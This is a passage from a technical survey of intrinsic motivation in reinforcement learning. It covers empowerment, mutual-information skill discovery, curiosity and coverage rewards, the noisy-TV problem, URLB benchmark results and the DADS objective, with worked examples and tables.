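Empowerment has some support from psychology. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates it to learned helplessness, Martin Seligman's idea that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being stuck in them can harm their mental health. The paper also cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. In simulation, an agent that maximises empowerment can learn to balance a pole on a cart without a reward for balancing it.

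Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, tested whether empowerment also goes along with good exploration. They had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The players saw no score and had no instructions about what to aim for. The researchers measured progress mainly by achievements such as collecting materials and building tools, and compared it with three quantities:

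- the entropy of the states a player had visited
- information gain, which was high when a player tried unfamiliar actions
- empowerment, which they estimated from the effects of each player's actions and added up over all states.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress, but information gain showed no such relation. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that visiting varied states matters more at first and gaining control later. They also cite a 2023 study by Franziska Brändle and colleagues, which found that players of the game *Little Alchemy* preferred actions that made more actions possible later.

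Part of the Crafter correlation probably comes from how the researchers measured empowerment. They treated an action that a player had never tried in a state as having random effects, which gives it little empowerment. Players who tried more actions and found reliable effects therefore raised their own measured empowerment. The researchers also didn't train an agent to maximise empowerment, so the experiment doesn't show that such an agent would explore like a person.

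Empowerment favours predictable surroundings. In the grid-world experiments in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), this sometimes kept agents in a "comfort zone" that they already controlled, but at other times steered them away from harmful randomness that distracted curious agents. In the simpler of the two kinds of agent tested, combining empowerment with a reward for gaining information gave a better balance between exploration and safety.

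### Control over things nobody cares about

Controlling many outcomes doesn't help a robot with a task if it can't produce the one the task requires. A robot that can set each of eight joints to any of four distinguishable angles has 16 bits of control over its pose. Being able to leave a door open or closed adds only one bit, even if the task depends only on the door.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a formal version of this objection. In its example, an assistant decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person. One is a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to all of the person's goals. The other can achieve any one of four goals. The person has three steps.

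With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of the four goals at step 1, 2 or 3, or reach none, which allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore choose the board, and the person will reach none of the goals. Counting only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did, gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the useful controls, so the assistant makes the same choice.

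Rewarding outcomes that reveal the person's goal wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a person has two possible goals and achieves the one they pursue 90% of the time, while failures look the same for both. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Such a swap is harmless for an agent choosing among its own skills, because it can try each skill and keep the one that works.

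The state with the highest empowerment is often not the one where outcomes reveal the most about the goal, even when every outcome is a possible goal. In 1,000 random environments that met this condition, the two states were the same only 57.8% of the time.

### Assistants and bystanders

Maximising a person's empowerment is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants, but it may also affect other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals. One version of the assistant received a reward for the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither received any reward for the bystander's empowerment.

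The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if that bystander had less influence over later states than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
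| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and stood in it. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. The high rate for assistants that inferred goals and could freeze people may have come from treating the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment version already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it predicted the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

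Empowerment was therefore the less harmful of the two objectives, but it left out the bystander. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Weighting the two people equally was also a choice, since the definition of empowerment includes no rule for weighing one person's control against another's.

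### Policies as points in a polytope

A set of skills could still be good preparation even if no single number for control is. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether maximising mutual information finds the right set. They describe each policy by its *state distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted:

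ρ(s) = (1 − γ) [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …].

In an environment with three states, ρ consists of three numbers that sum to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. For a task that rewards states, the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ is

Σ ρ(s) r(s).

The environment may make some points in the triangle unachievable. But if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the policies that achieve them. A single policy can also produce the same state distribution. The achievable points form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners.

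The return is linear in ρ, so its maximum is always at a corner, though other points may tie with it. Similarly, a tilted flat board always has a corner at its highest point. Conversely, every corner is the best point for some reward. To be ready for every task that rewards states, an agent would need a skill for every corner.

The number of corners can be very large. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are |A|^|S| such policies, and in some environments each corresponds to a different corner. Even four actions and ten states can give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners.

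Maximising mutual information finds far fewer. The mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average over all skills, ρ̄:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)].

The divergence D is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The numbers in the rest of this section are in nats. A skill that is not at a corner is a mixture of corners, and replacing it with those corners raises the mutual information. So if the number of skills is unlimited, all of them end up at corners. When the mutual information is at its maximum, every skill the agent uses has the same divergence from ρ̄, and no other policy has a larger one.

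Eysenbach and colleagues use this to bound the number of distinct skills. The average ρ̄ has |S| − 1 free numbers, because its entries sum to 1, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills are enough to fix all the unknowns. A further skill could have the same divergence only by coincidence, which the researchers rule out by assuming that the corners do not lie on a common "circle" around some point. There are therefore at most |S| distinct skills. In the example with ten states, the agent would learn at most ten distinct skills from a million possible corners, and any additional codes would duplicate them.

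Changing the objective in obvious ways doesn't solve the problem. If the agent maximises the information that both states and actions give about the skill, the limit rises to |S| × |A|, but in one of the paper's examples the agent still finds only three of six corners. Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds them all. A complete set would also be hard to use, since searching a million skills for the best one could take longer than learning the task.

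### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent acts once and ends up in one of three states, where it stays. It has three actions, which lead to the states with these probabilities:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If we leave out the starting state, the three rows are the points at the corners of the achievable triangle. The limit of |S| = 3 skills would allow one for each corner.

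The maximum uses only A and B, each half the time. Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the divergence of A from it is

0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.45) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 0.45) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

B has the same divergence by symmetry, so the mutual information is 0.31. The divergence of C is

2 × 0.4 ln (0.4 / 0.45) + 0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04.

C is much closer to the average, so using it would lower the score. If the agent used all three actions equally often, the mutual information would fall to 0.22.

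Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for ending in state 3. A and B both earn 0.1 on average, while C would earn 0.2. The agent has dropped C, the best action for this task, so no choice or mixture of its skills can average more than 0.1. More practice would not help, because the agent has already maximised its objective.

### The best starting point

Skills that are not the best for a task may still be a good place to start learning it. Eysenbach and colleagues measure this with a cost that has two parts:

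cost = (best possible reward − reward after adapting) + D(ρ_adapted ‖ ρ_start).

The first part is the *regret*, the reward the agent misses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. The agent chooses ρ_adapted to minimise the total, and an adversary chooses the reward function to maximise it. According to the theorem, the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case total is ρ̄, the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. Its worst-case total equals the mutual information.

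The proof has four steps:

1. For a given reward, the best ρ_adapted(s) is proportional to ρ_start(s) e^r(s), so the agent shifts its time towards states with higher rewards.
2. Substituting this makes the cost equal to the best possible reward minus ln Σ ρ_start(s) e^r(s).
3. Suppose the adversary wants the agent to have to imitate a policy with state distribution ρ⁺. Its most damaging reward is r(s) = ln ρ⁺(s) − ln ρ_start(s), up to a constant, and the cost is then D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ_start).
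4. The adversary picks the policy with the largest divergence, so the best starting point is the one that makes this largest divergence as small as possible. A known result in information theory identifies that point as ρ̄.

The formula in step 1 can produce a distribution that no policy achieves. The result still holds, because the agent can always adapt to the best policy, with a penalty equal to that policy's divergence from the starting point.

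In the three-action example, the worst-case costs are as follows.

| Starting distribution | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 0.31 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.32 |
| C | 0.35 |
| A | 1.46 |

The average of A and B is the best starting point, although the agent would still have to rediscover C to do well on the task that rewards state 3. Starting from A is far worse, because the adversary can then reward B.

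The theorem also implies that the best set of skills visits every reachable state. If ρ_start gave a reachable state zero probability, the divergence for a policy that visits it would be infinite. In the earlier grid, four skills that stepped into neighbouring cells reached the maximum mutual information, but only for an agent limited to four codes. Without that limit, the agent could raise the mutual information by adding skills for the other cells.

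The theorem offers limited reassurance for a robot. It applies only to a finite number of states, but a robot's joint angles are continuous. The adversary may also reward any state, so a task that rewards a knee angle of 0.51 radians counts as much as one that rewards crossing the room.

The adaptation step is also idealised, because it assumes that the agent can shift its state distribution directly. A real agent changes the weights of a neural network and has to explore to discover how those changes affect the states it visits. If the Ant's skills are all poses, a walking policy might diverge only moderately from their average and still be very hard to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic". They also assume that the skills can represent every policy, whereas in practice one network of limited size has to represent them all.

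### Averages instead of worst cases

Ollivier's later work connects mutual information with average performance. In this work, the agent summarises each reward function as a short code z and follows the policy for that code. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code maximises the average of all the rewards that share it. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 in the left room, another gives a reward of 1 in the right room, and both are equally likely. With separate codes, the agent gets 1 on either task. If the tasks share a code, the average reward is ½ in both rooms, so the agent gets only ½ on average. The main problem is therefore to decide which tasks should share a code.

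When the code is a linear summary of the reward, the average return under white noise depends on φ(s)·z, the match between a learned representation of the state and the code. Training then alternates between improving each policy so that it visits states with high φ(s)·z and adjusting φ to raise φ(s)·z in the states that the policy visits. VISR, a skill-learning method from 2019, was derived from mutual information but trains in almost exactly the same way. The two methods differ only in how they scale φ and z.

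So at least one version of mutual-information skill learning nearly maximises average performance on unknown tasks. But this holds when the tasks are drawn from white noise, the distribution under which a slightly different pose is worth as much as a different room. Ollivier also warns that white noise and similar distributions can lead to narrow representations when used alone, and shows how to combine them with other distributions, such as one over tasks that reward only a few scattered states.

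### Can the agent recover the true state?

Skill learning might also be useful for the representation it produces. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the first result of this kind for reinforcement learning. They study Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a method that gives each skill a direction z and rewards the agent when its representation of the state moves in that direction. Under certain conditions, the representation matches the true state up to a linear map:

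φ(o) = A s,

where o is what the agent observes, such as a camera image, s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix.

The conditions are demanding. The skills must span all the dimensions of the state, each change of state must identify a single skill, and the changes must be spread evenly over all directions, with each skill's changes clustered around its own z. Training must also find the best possible solution. The evidence for the two conditions about directions comes from measurements of the *learned* representation, which is weaker than evidence from the true states.

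In experiments where the half-cheetah, the Ant and a four-legged robot observed their states directly, a linear map recovered the true states well. With camera images, it recovered individual states well but changes between them less accurately. Using a small fixed set of skills reduced both the accuracy and the range of states the Ant visited.

The paper also proves that a policy with completely random actions cannot produce distinguishable skills, because its actions don't depend on z. It gives this as a reason to avoid strong rewards for randomness, though the proof covers only the extreme case, not the small bonus that DIAYN uses.

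The problem of scale remains because a linear map can stretch some parts of the state and shrink others. A small bend of the knee may therefore change the representation more than a walk across the room. The representation may also not need to capture the full state. When the Ant's representation was too small to hold the whole state in linear form, it captured the state less accurately, but the Ant still performed well on new tasks.

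## Seeking what is new (curiosity and coverage)

An agent can have recognisable skills, or many options open to it, without ever travelling far. Rewarding it for finding something new directly encourages it to explore further. Researchers have measured novelty by how badly a model predicts the next state, how much several models' predictions of it differ, and how widely the visited states are spread.

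### Rewarding prediction errors

Curiosity methods train a network alongside the policy to predict what will happen next, and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the reward is

r = ‖g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next state, φ is a learned representation and g is the prediction. ICM trains φ on a side task, which is to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. Details that have nothing to do with the action, such as passing clouds, don't help with this task and tend to drop out of φ.

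In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. They hid the end of each episode from the agent, because in some games a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for a high score, as it was for the Gym hopper. With representations like ICM's, the curious agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels. Two curious players in *Pong* learned to rally for so long that they broke the game emulator, and an Ant learned something like a walk.

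In some games, though, curiosity did worse than acting at random. Burda and colleagues suggest that it works in so many others because game designers place new things along the route to a higher score. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated with every hit. Losing the last life restores the original pattern, which the agent can already predict, so a curious agent tries to stay alive. Hitting bricks also earns points, so seeking new patterns raises the agent's score even though its reward doesn't include points.

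### The noisy TV

Prediction error stays high wherever the outcome is random. The standard thought experiment is a television that changes channel at random when the agent presses a button.

Suppose the reward is −ln p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability that the model gave to what happened. If each press of the button selects one of 16 equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/16, so every press earns ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, however long the agent has been watching. Suppose also that opening a door earns 8 nats the first time, and that this reward halves with each later opening. The total from the door never exceeds 16 nats, which is less than the agent gets from six presses of the button. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing the button forever has a return of about 277 nats.

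Watching television is therefore the single best solution, even though it is useless. Longer training makes it more attractive, because the rewards for everything learnable shrink while the reward for noise does not. In a fully predictable world, by contrast, the agent eventually predicts everything, so all behaviours tie at zero reward.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a maze with nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. An agent with only that reward never found the room, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed its channel, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, though some still succeeded eventually. ICM's representation gives little protection here because the agent's own action changes the picture.

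When an agent seeks prediction errors, random noise can stop its model from learning much at all. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a 30 × 30 grid in which half the cells show 200 random bits, redrawn on every visit. The best guess for each bit is ½, which leaves an error of √200 × ½ ≈ 7.07. Everything in the other half of the grid was learnable, but after 35,000 steps the model's average error there was still 7.11 when the agent sought prediction errors. The error fell to 2.94 when the agent sought improvements in prediction instead.

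### Rewards that resist noise

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both of those rewards in 1991, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. The reward for improvement resists noise because a model stops improving on a random source once it has learned the average outcome.

Disagreement, a method from 2019, uses several models. It rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions:

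r = Var{g₁(s, a), …, g_N(s, a)}.

Suppose five models predict whether a new door will open, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. Before training, their predictions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The door opens, and after one update all five predict 1. If the models instead predict a coin flip that comes up 0 or 1, all five learn to predict 0.5.

| What the agent observes | Average squared error | Disagreement | Improvement after an update |
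|---|---|---|---|
| The door, for the first time | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| The door, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin, after learning | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The models mispredict every coin toss, but their predictions agree, so the agent gets no reward for tossing the coin. Until the models have trained on enough tosses, however, their predictions differ, and the agent is rewarded for noise as if it could be learned.

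A method can also estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. If a model correctly expects a variance of 0.25 for the coin, the remainder is 0. But a model can only estimate this variance from data, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) argues that such methods waste much of their early experience on noise. The paper describes the problem as still open.

Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards improvement. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is the expected log error before the update minus the current log error. If an update halves the error from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 ≈ 0.69. For the coin, it is ln 0.25 − ln 0.25 = 0. Under assumptions that include normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned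 nothing from the data. Comparing the current model with a single earlier model would not be enough, because the difference can be negative even when the model has learned something.

Random network distillation (RND) changes what the agent has to predict. A network f with random, frozen weights turns each state into a vector, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce it:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

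The target for a given state never changes, so a coin that has landed on both sides many times causes almost no prediction error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without any reward from the game, agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. They scored best while interacting with objects such as keys, but their scores did not stay high because they had no reason to continue once this became repetitive.

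The sources disagree about whether RND avoids the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues argue that it does, because the target is not random, but *URLB*, a benchmark paper by Laskin and colleagues, lists RND among the vulnerable methods. The answer probably depends on what the TV shows. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) distinguishes a screen that flips between a few preset images from one with an endless supply of new ones. RND's second network can learn the preset images, but TV static never repeats, so the error may never go away.

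### Spreading out over the states

Coverage methods maximise H(S), the entropy of the states the agent visits, without needing a prediction. H(S) is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. On the 10 × 10 grid from earlier, mutual information was the same for stepping to neighbouring cells and for roaming, but H(S) is higher for roaming.

A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so researchers cannot estimate the entropy by counting visits. Instead, they use the distance to a state's nearest neighbours among those already visited. Where states are crowded, these distances are short and the density is high. For N states with d dimensions, the estimate is

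H(S) ≈ constant + (d/N) Σ ln ‖sᵢ − NN_k(sᵢ)‖,

where NN_k(sᵢ) is the k-th nearest neighbour of sᵢ. APT, a method from 2021, turns this into a reward. In the *URLB* version, the agent compares each state with a random batch of its past states, takes the average distance D to the 12 nearest, and receives r = ln(1 + D).

Suppose a batch has four positions along a corridor, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 metres, and the agent computes its reward from one nearest neighbour instead of 12. The reward is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.10 at each of the first three positions and ln 5.8 ≈ 1.76 at the last. If the corridor shrank to a thousandth of its length, the reward at the last position would be only about 0.005. Unlike mutual information, this reward therefore depends on scale.

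But the agent has to measure distance in some set of variables, and most of a robot's variables describe its body. If each of the Ant's eight joints can take ten distinguishable angles, varying all of them evenly gives 8 × ln 10 ≈ 18.4 nats of entropy. Covering a floor of 100 × 100 cells evenly gives 2 × ln 100 ≈ 9.2 nats. The agent can do both, but flailing on the spot gives twice as much entropy as covering the floor and is easier to learn. Static on a screen is also a problem, because two random images of it are usually far apart.

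### Rewarding the familiar

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reverses the sign and rewards the agent for avoiding surprise:

r(s) = ln p_θ(s),

where p_θ is a model fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. If a robot has spent 90% of an episode upright and 10% on the floor, being upright earns ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and being on the floor earns ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. A reward of −ln p_θ(s), which favours novelty, would have the same sizes with the opposite signs.

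Agents with this reward learned to clear rows in *Tetris* and to dodge fireballs in the shooting game *Doom*. In both games, an agent that does nothing soon ends up in unfamiliar states, so it has to act to stay in familiar ones. In a quiet room, a robot can stay in familiar states without acting, and one that has been lying on the floor since the start of the episode earns as much reward as one that has been standing.

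So agents with opposite rewards both learned to keep a game going. In *Breakout*, losing leads back to a familiar pattern, so an agent that seeks novelty learns to avoid losing. An agent that avoids novelty learns to clear rows in *Tetris*, because a neglected board fills up with unfamiliar patterns. Neither reward includes a preference for survival. Whether seeking or avoiding surprise leads to useful behaviour depends on the environment. Novelty alone is therefore a poor answer to Sharma's question about meaningful properties, since someone has to know whether to reward or penalise it.

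### Small worlds and large ones

For a small world, there is a guarantee that exploration will be enough for any later task. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their method works as follows:

1. For each state, give the agent a temporary reward for reaching it, and train a policy to do so as often as possible.
2. Act with these policies, try the different actions, and record what happens.
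3. Use the record to estimate the probability of each next state.
4. When a task arrives, use the estimated probabilities to plan a policy for it.

The method can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, since they add little to any return. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as

S² A × (a power of H) / ε²,

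where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible return. After that, the agent can plan for any number of reward functions without further practice.

This avoids the problem in the earlier three-action example, where the agent dropped action C and later needed it. A reward-free explorer would have tried C and recorded the result. Its behaviour during practice doesn't have to be useful, because it takes only the record into the second phase.

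The amount of exploration needed grows quickly with the size of the world. Doubling the sides of a 10 × 10 grid raises S from 100 to 400 and multiplies S² by 16. With eight joints that can each take ten angles, S is 100 million and S² is 10¹⁶, before counting positions or speeds. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the factor S²A in the worst case.

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) tested exploration methods on an Ant whose 29-dimensional state includes its position on the floor. Dividing each dimension into just ten levels gives 10²⁹ combinations. At 20 actions per second, visiting each one once would take about 10²⁰ years. Physics rules out many of these combinations, but far too many remain to visit them all.

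In experiments by Park and colleagues, ICM, RND, APT and Disagreement all failed to cover the Ant's surroundings, and their behaviour was mostly chaotic. The researchers suggest that such agents can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without exploring the rest of the environment. METRA, the researchers' own skill-learning method, covered more of the floor, even though the measure favoured exploration methods. It counted every part of the floor that an agent entered at any point in training, and exploration methods may visit different places at different times.

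The count also favours agents that move across the floor. An agent that found a million new poses in one corner would score poorly, even though it had visited many states. The result is therefore good evidence that seeking novelty doesn't make the Ant travel, but weaker evidence that these methods failed at their own objective. These methods did reasonably well in a simulated kitchen, where there were objects to move.

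### Does novelty help with later tasks?

The *URLB* benchmark, described earlier, measures usefulness more directly. Besides the four-legged robot (the quadruped), it includes a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk, run and flip, and a robot arm that has to reach four targets.

Laskin and colleagues compared three families of methods. ICM, Disagreement and RND reward a model's errors or uncertainty. APT and ProtoRL reward coverage, with ProtoRL measuring distances to learned cluster centres instead of to random past states. DIAYN, SMM and APS learn skills. The first two families did about equally well, and the skill methods lagged behind. After 2 million practice steps, APT and ProtoRL led when agents observed the state directly, and ICM led when they saw only camera images. One exception was APS, which combines skills with APT's reward and had the best score on all four quadruped tasks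 after just 100,000 practice steps with direct observations.

Most methods lost 20–50% of their performance when learning from images. The table shows how some image-based scores changed with the length of practice.

| Method and task | No practice | 100,000 steps | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM, quadruped: stand | 309 | 329 | 398 | 430 | 506 |
| RND, quadruped: stand | 309 | 350 | 453 | 559 | 561 |
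| Disagreement, walker: walk | 141 | 192 | 348 | 433 | 424 |
| ICM, walker: stand | 212 | 315 | 499 | 534 | 401 |
| ProtoRL, walker: run | 41 | 135 | 85 | 84 | 87 |
| APT, walker: run | 41 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 25 |

Longer practice helped the quadruped to stand but did little for running on the walker, and APT's agents ran worse than those that had not practised. Laskin and colleagues regard this failure to improve as potentially the methods' biggest drawback. One possible reason is that the second phase starts from the *last* policy of the first. If a curiosity-driven agent learns to walk after 500,000 steps, walking may no longer be surprising by 2 million, and its policy will by then be pursuing whatever still is.

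### Contrastive Intrinsic Control and later scores

Skill learning caught up by borrowing the coverage reward. Laskin, Liu and colleagues, in *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022), start from the mutual information between skills and transitions, where a transition τ = (s, s′) is a pair of successive states:

I(τ; Z) = H(τ) − H(τ | Z).

The method, CIC, estimates H(τ) from nearest neighbours and uses the estimate as the reward. A separate *contrastive* loss trains the representation in which CIC measures these distances. Given a batch of transitions and the skills that produced them, two networks learn to give each skill a vector similar to that of its own transition and different from those of the other transitions. CIC works with skill codes of 64 numbers, whereas earlier skill methods with continuous codes used at most ten.

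With direct observations, CIC scored 79% higher on *URLB* than APS, the next-best skill method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the next best overall. Without the contrastive training, the quadruped's behaviour collapsed. On the walker and the quadruped, a reward for coverage alone gave an average score of 0.80, and adding a reward for recognisable skills lowered it to 0.62. Laskin and colleagues think the two rewards may have been badly balanced.

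An agent can score well after fine-tuning even if its behaviour during practice didn't look useful. Fixing a particular code in CIC could isolate balancing or walking, but most of its skills were chaotic, and the researchers warn that the chaotic ones would probably break a real robot.

By 2025 the best scores had risen only a little. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods on the benchmark with direct observations. Each method's score is the mean of the middle half of its runs, as a percentage of the score for a solved task. The paper's own method, SD3, reached 77.4%, ahead of the contrastive method BeCL at 75.4% and CIC at 75.2%. APT reached 67.7% and METRA 61.0%, although METRA had covered more floor than APT in METRA's own experiments, so wider coverage evidently does not guarantee quicker adaptation.

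Scores from images improved more, largely because researchers switched the underlying learning algorithm to Dreamer, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions. With Dreamer, SD3 reached 93.4% on the walker and 77.6% on the quadruped, and CIC reached 91.3% and 75.9%. APT, which in 2021 had scored lower on the walker than an agent with no practice, now reached 88.2% on the walker and 62.0% on the quadruped.

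### Adding exploration to skill learning

If seeking novelty makes the agent explore and recognisability sorts its behaviour into skills, combining them should produce skills that reach more states. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) does this in separate stages. The agent first collects states spread as evenly as possible. A network then divides these states among a fixed number of codes, and the agent learns a skill for each code that reaches the states belonging to it.

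On the 10 × 10 grid with four codes, each code has to account for about 25 cells, so four skills that step to neighbouring cells are no longer enough. But the method is limited by its first stage, which determines the states the skills must cover. If the Ant spends that stage trying out poses, the codes will represent poses.

DISDAIN, from Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, addresses a problem that Gregor and colleagues had noticed, that a discriminator's poor guesses in new states discourage the agent from visiting them. It trains several discriminators and adds a bonus where they disagree:

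r = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator gives the first skill a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the bonus is about 0.37. If both discriminators give it 50% because the two skills overlap in that state, the bonus is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The agent is therefore rewarded for reaching states where the discriminators lack data, but not for skills that are hard to tell apart.

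Strouse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well in this small world, but counting visits is impractical in Atari games. DISDAIN also increased the number of skills in Atari, while RND did not, and a larger RND bonus made the results worse.

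The bonus disappears once the discriminators agree, and the agent then optimizes only the original objective. DISDAIN helps the agent find more distinguishable skills, but two skills can still differ by only a slight bend of the knee.

SD3 gives each skill one reward for keeping away from the others and another for exploring. With d_z(s) for the density of skill z's visits to state s, the first reward is

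r = ln [λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′))],

where the sum runs over the other skills. Suppose there are two equally likely skills. In a state that only one of them visits, it earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In a state that both visit equally often, each earns 0 if λ = 1 and 0.29 if λ = 2. With λ = 1 the objective is exactly the mutual information, and a larger λ penalises overlap less. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that skills could reach the maximum by each staying in a single state of its own.

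The second reward is there to prevent this. It comes from the network that estimates the densities, and in a world with a finite number of states it is approximately

(number of states / 2) / (number of visits by this skill + a small constant).

With 100 states, a state is worth about 50 on a skill's first recorded visit, 5 on the tenth and 0.5 on the hundredth. The agent receives the first reward plus α times the second. In a maze, α = 0.04 worked well, while 0.02 left areas unexplored and 0.08 scattered the ends of the skills' paths. This is the fixed-weight compromise from the earlier x and y example, and the researchers had to find the right weight by trial and error.

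SD3 tolerates some noise. When the researchers added random noise during practice, it kept 86% of its usual score on average, compared with 72% for CIC. But its exploration reward still encourages the agent to visit every unvisited state, whether that state is a new room or a new knee angle.

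## Skills with predictable effects (DADS)

In 2019, Sharma and colleagues proposed Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), which trains an agent's skills together with a model that predicts their effects. DADS favours skills that change the environment in ways the agent can predict, whereas an agent that seeks novelty heads for whatever it cannot yet predict. Knowing what each skill will do lets the agent plan with its skills as soon as it receives a task. DADS was also Sharma's own answer to the 2020 question about meaningful properties.

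### From states to changes of state

DIAYN's objective measures how much a state reveals about the skill. The DADS objective measures how much the next state s′ reveals about it when the observer already knows the current state s:

I(s′; z | s) = H(z | s) − H(z | s′, s).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z).

H(s′ | s) is the observer's uncertainty about the next state when they don't know the skill. It is large when different skills have different effects. H(s′ | s, z) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the skill, and it is small when each skill's effects are predictable.

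Suppose the Ant has two equally likely skills, one that steps left and one that steps right. The first term, which measures diversity, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats and the second is 0, so the score is 0.69. If the Ant stands still under both skills, its behaviour is also perfectly predictable, but the diversity term drops to 0, so the score is 0.

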